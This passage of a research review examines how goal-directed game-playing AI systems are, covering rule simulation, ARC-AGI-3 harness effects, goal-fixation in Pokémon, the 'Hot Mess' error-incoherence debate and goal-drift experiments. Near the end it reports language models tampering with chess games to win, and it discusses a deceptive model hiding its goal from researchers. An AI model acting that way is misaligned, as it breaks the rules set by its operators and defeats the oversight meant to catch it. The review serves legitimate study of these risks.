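*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) is the study closest to this question. It trained small networks, built like language models, on pairs of games related to Othello, in which a player captures a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own. In one variant, a capture flips only the two discs at the ends of the line, and in another it removes the captured discs from the board. The networks were given only lists of moves and learned to predict which moves were legal next.

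Learning two games hardly reduced the networks' accuracy, and the networks did not keep a separate model for each game. Editing a network's representation of the board in one game worked almost as well with a probe trained on the other game as with a probe trained on that game. The differences were concentrated where the rules conflict. When an opening was legal in both games, a small mechanism in the middle layers determined which rules the network applied, and editing that mechanism could switch the rules.

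This is evidence about how one network can hold several world models, but it is weak evidence about goals because the networks did not play to win. The same method could be used on a network that learns both ordinary Sokoban and a version in which the boxes must end up in the corners. If both games used the same set of path channels and a separate signal selected the destination, the network would have a general planner with a swappable goal. If the games used two unrelated sets of channels, the network would be two narrow players sharing weights.

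The other general system that researchers have inspected is a language model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. Arghal and colleagues trained probes on its activations as it moved through their grid worlds. The probes recovered a rough map, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, and plans several moves long. The activations held more of the layout and longer plans before the model reasoned in text, and were more narrowly about the next move afterwards.

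If the model moves the wrong way and its internal map places the goal in that direction, the move probably reflects an error in the map rather than a change of goal. The model's moves were broadly consistent with its map, even though the map was often imprecise. But this evidence comes from probes, which show what information the model holds, not what it uses. Showing that the map guides the model's moves would require edits like those in the Sokoban and maze studies.

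## Language models on games they have not seen

Researchers can also test how well a language model represents a game without looking inside the network. They ask it for the position after a move and compare its answer with what the rules imply. Świechowski and colleagues did this for 35 games written in the Game Description Language, the logic language used in the old competitions, and checked the answers with an exact simulator. They tested two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, and two models whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B.

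### Working out what the rules imply

The models had four tasks. An answer counted as fully correct only if it contained everything it should and nothing else:

| Task | Gemini Pro | Gemini Flash | GPT-OSS | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the next state after a move | 95.6% | 83.6% | 80.6% | 31.3% |
| List every legal move | 83.9% | 69.1% | 71.1% | 14.1% |
| Give the state after five moves | 73.4% | 59.1% | 38.9% | 13.3% |
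| Choose five legal moves and give the resulting state | 65.3% | 46.9% | 34.7% | 9.6% |

Llama's next states were often nearly right, overlapping with the correct ones by 82% on average, but a single wrong fact spoils a position.

Listing legal moves was harder than applying a move. In chess, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the correct next state 85% of the time but the full list of legal moves in only 15% of positions. This would matter in a real match because a player can't choose a move it has overlooked. The old competition programs didn't have this problem because they derived their legal moves by logical inference.

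Errors also build up over a sequence. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had an independent 95.6% chance of getting each step right, it would get five in a row right about 80% of the time. Its actual rate was 73.4%, perhaps partly because it also had to work out the starting position from the rules.

Renaming the symbols in the rules lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on the five-move task from 73.4% to 64.3% with random strings, 58.3% with numbered placeholders such as "term1", and 52.3% with unrelated dictionary words such as "chair". Misleading words apparently hurt performance more than meaningless symbols did. With placeholders, the loss grew from about 9 percentage points after one move to 18 after ten.

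Świechowski and colleagues call the overall loss mild and conclude that the models can reason from the rules alone. That is fair for the two Gemini models, but GPT-OSS fell from 38.9% to 8.3% with placeholders and to 1.4% with dictionary words. GPT-OSS seems to have relied heavily on names that are arbitrary under the rules.

The most revealing mistake came in the trading game *farmers*, whose author had left out the rules that carry a player's goods forward. As a result, a player who buys or grows one item loses any goods of other types. Gemini 2.5 Pro could point out the omission when asked, but when the Gemini models predicted states, they kept those goods, as a sensible version of the game would. They also kept facts about unused white squares in small versions of checkers, and proposed diagonal moves in a game that allows only four directions.

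So in *farmers*, the models simulated the game they expected instead of the one they were given. None of the four tasks requires a model to win, but a player that misremembers the rules in this way could pursue the right goal while appearing to pursue a different one.

### Code world models

One remedy is to have the language model write the rules down as a program and leave the simulation to a computer. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, describe a DeepMind system that prepares for a new game like this:

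1. The system plays five complete games with random moves and records the states, legal moves and rewards.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro reads these records and the rules in ordinary language, then writes a Python program that lists legal moves, updates the state, detects the end of the game and awards the reward.
3. Software turns every recorded step into tests. If the program predicts a different next state, for example, it fails.
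4. The language model receives the error message from a failed test and repairs the program. The system keeps several versions, and favours those that pass many tests or have had few repairs.
5. Once the program passes every test, or the budget for repairs runs out, Monte Carlo tree search uses it to choose moves, with 1,000 simulations for each.

For games with hidden information, the language model also writes a function that samples histories consistent with what the player has seen. A poker player, for example, can't simulate a hand without assuming something about the other cards.

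Lehrach and colleagues tested the system on ten games, including four they had invented so that no model could have read about them. Its main opponent was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose moves directly and was given the same rules and the same five records. The system matched or beat it in nine games. In the five games without hidden information, the system won every matchup and played about as well as a tree search with the true rules, so its translation of the rules lost very little.

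The exception was Hand of War, one of the invented games with hidden information. The system unexpectedly did better at it when its training records left out that information. Lehrach and colleagues suspect that this let the language model write a simpler program.

Gin rummy was the hardest game to translate. After 500 calls to the language model, the program still got between a fifth and a quarter of test transitions wrong, probably because of the game's complicated scoring rules. The system still beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, mainly because Gemini played badly and often forfeited by failing to produce a valid move in time.

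In this design, the program contains the rules, the tree search looks ahead, and a separate reward function specifies what counts as success. To make three in a row lose at tic-tac-toe, a programmer would change only the reward function, whereas the Sokoban network had its goal built into the same weights that planned its routes.

In the games without hidden information, the language model contributes general knowledge and coding skill before play begins, but only the search pursues the goal during play. A mistake in the reward function would make the system competently pursue the wrong goal, and gin rummy shows that scoring rules are a likely place for mistakes. A person could find such a mistake by reading the code.

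Lehrach and colleagues also had the language model write formulas for scoring unfinished positions, which the early competition programs had scored by mobility. They generated several for each game and chose the best by tournament. The chosen formula helped considerably in a bargaining game when the system played second, but made no clear difference in most other games.

The approach may not always need a very large model. In *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models*, Serapio, Prakash and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to write such programs. After training on examples, the model wrote well-formed code more often, and further training with automatic checks made the code follow the rules better. Games with hidden information remained difficult.

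### ARC-AGI-3 and games without instructions

Both studies gave the models the rules, whereas a player of ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small puzzle games, has to discover what the controls do, how the objects behave and what it takes to finish a level. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells, has up to five keys and an undo button, and can sometimes click on a cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures, and their designers avoided making them resemble existing games.

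*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper on the benchmark, scores a player by how few actions it needs compared with people. For each completed level, the score is

(human actions / player's actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions, a player that needs 20 gets a score of 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

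In March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A player that finished only the first level of every five-level game, at human speed, would have scored 6.7%. The models therefore either failed most of the first levels or took far longer than people to finish them.

The Foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored only 48% on the 25 public games.

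*ARC-AGI-3* includes "goal-setting" among the abilities it tests, and describes an agent that decides what to aim for partly from its own intrinsic drive. But the prompt in the official tests begins with "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The model is given its goal and has to find out what winning involves. It can also see which level it is on, which gives it some feedback. High scores therefore show that a system can work out what a vague goal requires, but not that it forms its own goals.

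### From under 1% to 100% in eight months

Scores rose quickly over the rest of the year, but they depended heavily on the *harness*, the software that connects a model to a game and controls the model's inputs, memory and available actions. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* uses two harnesses. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and condenses long histories instead of cutting them off.

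| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The figure for Opus 5 comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the November scores with the adapted harness come from ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* doesn't label Fable 5.2's harness, but the model scored 79% with the standard harness, so the higher score must be from the adapted one. Zvi Mowshowitz gives the scores with the standard harness in two 2026 posts, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

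The ranking of the two November models depends on the harness. Fable 5.2 leads when a model must rely on its own notes, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads when the harness preserves the model's reasoning.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the September model kept notes in a compact shorthand of its own for objects, coordinates and planned moves. One entry was a plan to extend one mechanism to length 3, retract a second to 2, then shorten the first to 1. With the adapted harness, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Once a model understood a game, it generally played about as efficiently as people, although ARC Prize had expected models to need much more exploration even when they succeeded.

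In another test, Astra could also run code. For a maze game with guards, it wrote a route-finder, then added separate programs for combat, for moving patrols, and for comparing its predictions with what happened. This is much like a code world model, except that no researcher had told it to separate the simulator from the search. Astra wrote these tools as a means to an end, but only for the game it was playing. ARC Prize saw no sign that the model tried to break out of the restricted environment where its code ran.

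Smaller systems have also improved. ARC Prize runs a separate competition on hidden games, where entries have no internet access and so can't use the largest models. It gave its first interim award to Tufa Labs for a small open model that plays by writing and running Python (ARC Prize, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Tufa Labs won the final competition in December with 72.56%.

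Researchers disagree about what made these games hard. *ARC-AGI-3* rules out perception as the limiting factor, because some models that scored zero on a game could solve it once someone gave them the right strategy. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) claims in its subtitle that perception, not planning, governs performance. Its system scored 16.53 in the offline competition. Both papers could be right about different systems, since a small offline model may fail to recognise objects that a large one recognises easily.

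### Ordinary video games

Puzzle games that wait for each move leave out much of what makes video games difficult. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) used simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and the PC games shop Steam. A language model wrote these versions, and people tested them and helped correct them. The study compared seven models with 106 people, who each played ten games for two minutes per game. For the models, the game paused after every second of play. Each model received a description of the game and could keep notes.

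The best model scored 8.5% of the human median. This is a geometric mean, which gives low scores extra weight. A model that scored 1% of the human level on 35 games and 25% on the other 65 would average about 8% by this method, but nearly 17% by ordinary averaging. The real scores were roughly like this, with models making almost no progress on 30–40% of the games and usually reaching 10–30% of the human level on the rest.

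Models did worst on games that relied heavily on memory, planning or learning how the game works. Slow reactions were probably not the main cause, since they scored about the same on games that needed little coordination.

These were models such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which predate the rapid improvement on ARC-AGI-3, so 8.5% is a poor guide to what the strongest models can do now. OpenAI cites newer results, including a demonstration by the researcher Ethan Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2. The game came out after the model's training data ended, but it is a sequel, and the model could have known a good deal about the first game. One successful run also doesn't show how often the model would succeed.

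### Mistaken goals in Pokémon and after

Longer games test whether a model can keep to a goal for many hours. Google's 2025 technical report on Gemini 2.5 describes Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue. The model eventually finished the game, but it sometimes became fixated on impossible or irrelevant goals. For example, a thirsty guard in the game blocks the road until the player brings him a drink from a vending machine. In later remakes, the guard wants tea instead. Gemini spent many hours looking for the tea, which doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue.

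The model persistently pursued the tea, which would have made sense if its belief had been true. This is closer to the *farmers* error, in which knowledge of a more familiar game replaced the rules of the actual one, than to goal misgeneralization, because the model's final goal was still to finish the game. The harness could then make the error worse, because the model kept rereading a false belief once it had entered its notes and lists of goals.

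ARC Prize found similar behaviour in models from the first half of 2026. Its *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* compares 160 recorded attempts to known solutions, using coding agents whose findings researchers checked by hand. Both models often mistook an unfamiliar game for one they knew, such as Tetris, Frogger or Breakout, and wasted actions testing that game's rules.

Passing a level could reinforce a model's mistake about how a game worked. In one game, Opus 4.7 misinterpreted clicks as teleporting its character, but still finished the first level in 37 actions because the error didn't matter there. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but the model kept clicking on targets and never recovered.

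In the same game, GPT-5.5 correctly identified the two targets and the second character it could switch to, but it never committed to a plan. It understood the game more accurately than Opus 4.7, though neither model got far. Opus 4.7 was still more coherent in this game, by the definition used here, because its actions fitted one theory of how to win.

Newer models have finished Pokémon games too. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol beat Pokémon FireRed using only images of the screen, and Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, says Claude Fable 5 did the same from screenshots. These wins don't show that newer models no longer fixate, because Gemini 2.5 Pro fixated and still finished its game. FireRed also wouldn't expose the confusion about tea, because it is one of the remakes in which the guard wants tea.

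The better evidence of improvement comes from ARC-AGI-3. A model that needs half as many actions as people can't be spending many of them on false theories. But those games are short and have fixed rules. To find out whether newer models still fixate in long games, someone would need to review complete recordings and count the hours spent on goals that the game makes impossible.

### What the harness contributes

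Much of what looks like agency in these results depends on the harness. When OpenAI's researchers examined GPT-5.6 Sol's low score, they found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. So the model had to work out the game again each turn from a list of past moves and brief notes.

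OpenAI then ran the model, with the same weights, in a harness that kept its reasoning and summarised old material. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI reports that the model became much better at learning over time and at "employing coherent strategies".

For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered more than extra reasoning. It scored 96.7% with the adapted harness at the lowest reasoning setting, "none", and 62.7% with the standard harness at the highest.

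ARC Prize initially defended its standard harness, telling OpenAI that leaving out settings specific to one company keeps comparisons fair, The Decoder reports. It now publishes scores from both the standard harness and an adapted one. That seems right, because the standard harness tests what a model can do when it has to choose what to remember, while the adapted one tests the model under conditions closer to those its developer designed it for.

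A harness can also contain part of the solution. Before the benchmark's release, researchers built harnesses while looking at three of the public games, then tried them on the others. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one game, but left it at 0.0% on another game. The people who wrote the harness deserve some of the credit for the first result. Preserving a model's own reasoning, by contrast, adds no human ideas about how to play.

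Memory is an ability, so when a model wanders because the software has deleted its plan, the wandering is weak evidence of how strongly the model pursues its goal. The improvement from 13.3% to 38.3% therefore shows that the model and its memory together are more capable and coherent, not that the model's motivation has changed.

Some of the persistence also comes from the harness, which requests another action every turn until the model wins or reaches the limit on actions, so a model can play badly but can't quit early. In SIMA 2's longest demonstrations, a separate model kept track of the overall aim. These tests don't measure the kind of persistence a person shows by returning to a puzzle for hours without a reminder.

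Better memory preserves mistaken goals as well as sound ones, as the search for tea illustrates. To see how much the model itself contributes, researchers could let it play half a game, then change its notes to record a plausible but false objective, leaving the instruction to win unchanged. If the model tested that objective against the game and discarded it, it would be using its memory to pursue its goal. If it followed the notes regardless, much of its apparent commitment would have come from the notes.

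## Measurements of how consistently language models pursue a goal

A low game score doesn't show whether a language model lacks an ability or has it but doesn't use it. Several research teams have therefore tried to measure how fully models use their abilities, how consistent their errors are, and whether they keep to a goal over a long task.

### Score relative to ability

Everitt and colleagues compare a model's score with the score it could have reached by making full use of its abilities:

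goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of ability − random score)

Suppose random actions earn 10 points, full use of the model's abilities would earn 20, and the model earns 16. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.6. A result of 1 means full use, and 0 means the model did no better than chance. A result above 1 means the researchers underestimated what the model can do.

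It is difficult to find the score a model would get if it fully used its ability. Everitt and colleagues estimate it by testing the parts of a task separately. In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks, chosen from a set of three to five. The blocks are 5 to 10 cm tall, and the model can measure each as often as it likes, with a typical error of 10%. In a separate test, the model only has to estimate the height of one block. The researchers then simulate a builder that makes errors of the same size as the model's in that test and always stacks the two blocks that seem tallest. The average height of its towers over 10,000 simulations is the estimated score.

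In a second task, the model receives the heights and must divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal in height as possible. In a third, it must also build the towers, while the software replaces a fifth of its actions with random ones and sometimes interrupts it with passages from Wikipedia. The fourth combines measuring, planning and building.

The team tested eight models in spring 2025, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most did not fully use their abilities, especially when they had to gather information. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but did not take any more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their abilities fully. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified arrangement when that was the whole task, but no better than other models when building was part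 of a larger task, so it got a lower score.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and, with some exceptions, in a test of whether they would rebuild a collapsed tower. This suggests that the formula measures something fairly stable about a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers modestly, but they remained well short of what it could have built.

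The method assumes that models try harder on a short subtask than on a long task. A model that was equally careless at everything would score 1, because its carelessness would look like low ability. The tested models did worse on a subtask when it was part of a larger task, and the extra text they had to process did not explain the drop. The assumption therefore seems reasonable for these models, but a low score is still better evidence than a high one.

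### How well a goal predicts behaviour

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* proposes a different measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness. A system counts as goal-directed towards something to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming it is trying to achieve that thing, with whatever level of competence best fits what it does.

Suppose a mouse can see whether some cheese is to its left or its right, and walks towards it 80% of the time. Someone who knew nothing about the mouse's goal would give each direction a probability of 1/2, so the average logarithm of the probability they gave to the direction the mouse takes would be ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69. Someone who assumed the mouse wanted the cheese but made mistakes could give an 80% chance to it walking towards the cheese, which raises the average to 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50. The improvement, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness.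 A mouse that always reached the cheese would score 0.69.

This measure can confuse skill with motivation. Two mice might each go the wrong way a fifth of the time, one because it has poor eyesight and the other because it sees the cheese but doesn't always go for it. Both score 0.19. The formula that adjusts for ability gives the first mouse (0.8 − 0.5) / (0.8 − 0.5) = 1 and the second (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

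The same problem arises with language models. Arghal and colleagues found that their model chose the best move less often as its grid worlds grew larger and contained more walls. If we judged the model by those moves alone, it would seem less goal-directed in harder grid worlds.

With the 2024 measure, researchers don't have to split the task into parts or know the goal in advance. They can test a class of candidate goals to see which predicts behaviour best, so they might detect a standing goal that no prompt supplied. But the scores are hard to compare between games. A decision between two moves can add at most ln 2 ≈ 0.69, while a decision among 30 can add up to ln 30 ≈ 3.4. A flawless player of a game with many moves to choose from would therefore outscore a flawless player of a game with few, unless researchers divided each score by its maximum.

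### Error-incoherence

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied what models' failures look like. They wanted to know whether a model that fails is consistently doing the wrong thing or doing something different each time. They gave models the same tasks at least 30 times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = squared bias + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance measures how widely its answers scatter around that average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance. If the squared bias is 0.09 and the variance is 0.03, the error is 0.12 and the error-incoherence is 0.03 / 0.12 = 0.25.

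The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety, and the models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. Error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Harder questions tend to need longer reasoning, so Hägele and colleagues compared short and long attempts at the same question. The long attempts had much higher error-incoherence, although they were about as accurate as the short ones.

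A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence in most cases, and averaging several answers reduced it much more. In the example above, averaging three independent answers would cut the variance to 0.01 and the error-incoherence to 0.10. An agent that acts in the world often can't average several attempts, because it can't undo the first one.

Larger Qwen3 models made smaller errors at every level of difficulty. On easy questions, their errors were also more consistent. On the hardest questions, consistency stayed level or fell as model size increased, though the trend was noisy. Llama 3 models did not show this fall on general-knowledge questions.

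In a more artificial experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance, meaning that their ability to head for the right point improved faster than their ability to reach it reliably.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to be inconsistent, more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

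### Whether inconsistent errors imply weak goals

Error-incoherence describes only a system's failures, so it can be high in a system that pursues its goal very well. Consider a program playing a game in which perfect play always wins. We score a win as 1 and a loss as 0:

| Share of games won | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
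| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.99 |

In a game like this, error-incoherence equals the win rate. The program that almost always wins scores as the most incoherent, because its rare losses are exceptions to its usual behaviour.

RobertM (2026) made a similar objection in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. He argued that a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have a very high error-incoherence, but this would not show that it lacked its own goals. In the comments, one of the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name. The "Hot Mess" paper now uses "error-incoherence".

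Sohl-Dickstein, another of the researchers, replied that a model like RobertM's would still be safer, because any wrong goal it pursued would vary between copies and over time. This is a fair point about the model's failures, but it is not evidence of how persistently the model pursues a goal when it succeeds. The revised blog post states that the measure does not cover successful runs.

Consistent errors don't have to come from a wrong goal. The Gemini models that kept adding missing rules to the trading game *farmers* made systematic mistakes about how the game worked. RobertM makes the same point about the small networks in the artificial experiment, whose bias came from a lack of ability.

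Still, the measure offers some evidence about goal misgeneralization. The CoinRun agent failed in the same way almost every time, by running past the coin to the end of the level. A commenter who defended the study argued that a competent system with a wrong goal should usually fail in a consistent way like this. If most of a model's errors are inconsistent, a single wrong goal probably isn't causing most of them.

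That inference is weaker if a model hides its goal. Sohl-Dickstein says that such a model would appear biased, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its designers did not want. But RobertM says, in reply to a different commenter, that a deceptive model could look friendly while researchers were measuring it. The bias would then appear only in situations where the model acted on its goal.

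Some games also require randomness. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose each move with equal probability, and another commenter points out that the measure would count this as incoherence. Because the measure treats all variation as mistakes by the model, it suits puzzles with one right answer better than games of bluffing or chance.

The finding about model size is the most disputed. RobertM says larger models were as coherent or more coherent in most of the experiments. Sohl-Dickstein says smarter systems made less coherent errors in two of three settings. But one was the experiment with small networks, and the other was a survey, first reported in *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* (2023), in which 11 people ranked 60 entities by either intelligence or coherence. The evidence for language models themselves is mixed.

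The effect of reasoning length is better established, but its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of plausible reasoning may be able to justify more of the possible answers than a short one. If so, the questions would cause the greater variation among long attempts, whatever model was answering them.

*The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* offers another explanation. A model may lose track of its goal during a long task, fail to look for information it needs, or understand the situation and choose badly. The post predicts that losing track is the most common failure, and proposes repeating the goal just before the model decides. If this corrects the error, the model had the right goal but stopped using it.

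### Goal drift over a long task

*Goal drift* is an agent's gradual departure from its original goal. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tests for it in a simulated investment fund. A model is prompted either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in, and then buys and sells stocks each quarter. Some stocks suit one goal and some the other, so the model's trades show which goal it is pursuing.

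In the first test, the model received 30 quarters of emails and news articles that favoured the other goal, but no instruction to change. The drift score is the share of its money that the model spent on the right stocks in a run without pressure, minus the share it spent on them under pressure. If the share fell from 80% to 60%, the score is 0.2.

All four models drifted from the goal when the prompt simply stated it. Their scores were 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit and 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. A stronger prompt, which called profit or low emissions the model's "one and only goal", removed nearly all the drift.

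Such a large effect from a few words suggests that the instructions were partly ambiguous to the models. A fund manager who reads dozens of emails about emissions might reasonably conclude that the owners care about emissions. The emails also worked better when they appealed to the models' training to be helpful, harmless and honest, for example by saying that a change would help pension funds. The models may therefore have been pursuing a goal from training rather than no goal at all.

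In the second test, the prompt told the model to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to cutting emissions. After the switch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right stocks in all 240 runs, even when it had spent 64 quarters (more than 90,000 tokens of text) seeking profit. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Models failed to sell their old stocks more often than they bought the wrong new ones.

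Arike and colleagues then tested what caused the drift. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with one equally long message that repeated a single token, the models drifted much less, so length alone did not explain the drift. When they replaced the model's past replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of replaced replies. This suggests that models tend to copy patterns in the record of the task, though most of the correlations supporting this were not statistically significant.

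Copying its earlier trades could also make a model look more committed to its goal than it is. In the first test, copying alone could be enough for a model to resist the emails. The second test is harder to pass this way, because the goal changes and repeating the earlier trades becomes a mistake.

### Drift inherited from another model

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. It used a strong prompt and a new score that equals the share of money in the wrong stocks if the model invests everything. Every model except GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure.

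The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund from GPT-4o mini after that model had drifted from the original goal. The instructions still gave that goal, but several models continued GPT-4o mini's mistakes. In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the prompt after 15 quarters. In a third, the system prompt, which sets a model's overall instructions, gave one goal and the first user message gave the other.

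| Model | Under pressure alone | After taking over from GPT-4o mini | When the prompt's goal changed | When two instructions conflicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Almost no drift | Returned to the goal | Switched | Always followed the system prompt |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, without extended reasoning | Almost no drift | Drifted | Switched | Usually followed the user |
| Qwen3-235B | Almost no drift | Drifted | Usually kept the old goal | Followed the system prompt more often than Gemini |

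Apart from GPT-5.1's, the results don't fit a simple ranking from weak to strong commitment. Qwen3 failed to switch goals, but it also adopted another model's drift, so it was probably continuing the pattern in the record rather than holding on to its old goal. The XLand agent switched goals easily in the middle of a game, and its memory did not depend on its goal, whereas a language model's record of a task is full of actions that served the old goal.

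Extended reasoning sometimes helped. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reliably adopted the changed goal with it but usually failed to without it. But after taking over from GPT-4o mini, it often identified the right goal and still failed to pursue it effectively. In the longest test of this kind, most models spent new money correctly but kept the unsuitable stocks they had inherited. Only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio within ten quarters.

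Menon and colleagues also tried a simulated emergency room, where the model had to put insured patients first while under pressure to treat the sickest. The effect of inheriting another agent's record depended heavily on the setting. Drift also means something different here, because a model that abandons its instructions to save a dying patient may be acting on a goal from its training.

In long game runs, models have fixated on mistaken aims that they kept rereading in their notes. Inherited drift could arise similarly, since in both cases a record of earlier behaviour influences the model more than its stated goal does.

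### The case against an objective measure

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that all such scores describe how well a researcher's model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. One of their reasons is that the same behaviour fits many goals. If several goals predict the same movements, the 2024 measure gives them all the same score.

In grid-world experiments by Arghal and colleagues, when two routes to the exit were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key in 67% of runs. Its goal might have been to reach the exit, or to reach the exit with the key if it could do so without a longer route. Removing the route that offered the key at no extra distance would separate these two goals, but someone could always propose a third that fitted both results.

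One of Rajcic and Søgaard's examples replaces the mouse's cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so random behaviour looks the same as optimal behaviour for reaching the black hole. This is less damaging than it seems. Assuming a goal that doesn't favour any action won't improve our predictions, so the 2024 measure gives a score of zero. That seems right, since nothing the mouse does is evidence that it wants to be swallowed.

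Their example with two mice is more relevant to games. If both mice want the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, which in turn depends on what the other expects it to do. Working out the best strategies quickly becomes impractical as the number of possible decisions grows. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the opponent's behaviour and treating it as part of the environment, but the score then applies only to play against that opponent. A Go program might seem to play as well as it can against ordinary opponents and still lose to one trained to exploit it.

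Rajcic and Søgaard accept that adjusting for ability could in theory solve some of these problems. Everitt and colleagues also state the goal in the prompt, so they don't have to guess it. But they still have to decide how to divide the task into parts, and a different division could give a different score. In the drift experiments, researchers similarly had to decide which stocks counted as right and whether a late correction should cancel an early mistake.

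There is probably no single number for how goal-directed a system is. However, a score can depend on a researcher's choices and still be informative, just as a speed depends on what we measure it against. A score is more informative if reasonable changes to the method give similar results. Hägele and colleagues got similar results with different ways of dividing error into bias and variance, and Everitt and colleagues found that models ranked in a similar order across several tasks. The drift results were less consistent, since a model's apparent commitment changed a good deal from one test to the next.

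### From these scores to breadth of play

None of these studies compares models by the range of games they can play. Everitt and colleagues used only blocks, and the other experiments with language models used questions, software, grid worlds, investments and hospital patients.

The closest evidence on this question is that models' skill at the separate block-building subtasks had little relation to their goal-directedness. GPT-4o, for example, was among the most skilled builders but not among the most goal-directed models. This is a reason not to assume that a model with more abilities uses them more fully, though skill at stacking blocks is very different from competence at many games.

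These experiments also tested older models. The newest, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out before the models that learned to play ARC-AGI-3 more efficiently than people. Those later models might score very differently, particularly on gathering information, because finishing an unfamiliar game in few moves requires finding out how it works.

Researchers could also apply the formula that adjusts for ability to the comparison proposed earlier, between a copy of a network trained on one game and a copy trained on many, provided both copies had learned one game in common. They would measure how well each copy could list the legal moves, predict the next position and judge who was ahead. They could then estimate from these abilities how well each copy should play the shared game, and compare that with how well it did. If the copy trained on many games won more often but used the same share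 of its ability, the broader training would have made it more skilful but not more goal-directed.

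## Tests for power-seeking and other instrumental behaviour

Winning a queen in chess helps with almost any plan on the board. A program that edits the saved position to give itself a queen gains the same advantage by breaking the rules. The same planning could lead to either act, since both make winning more likely. But only acts outside the rules, such as disobeying an instruction or interfering with the software that runs the game, are directly relevant to safety.

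Most of the players described so far had no way to act outside the rules. Even when the XLand agent dominated weaker players, it used moves the game allowed. But language models often have access to a computer's command line, and some models told to win at chess have tampered with the game. A test of such models has to record whether they acted within the rules or outside them.

### Power and harm in the MACHIAVELLI games

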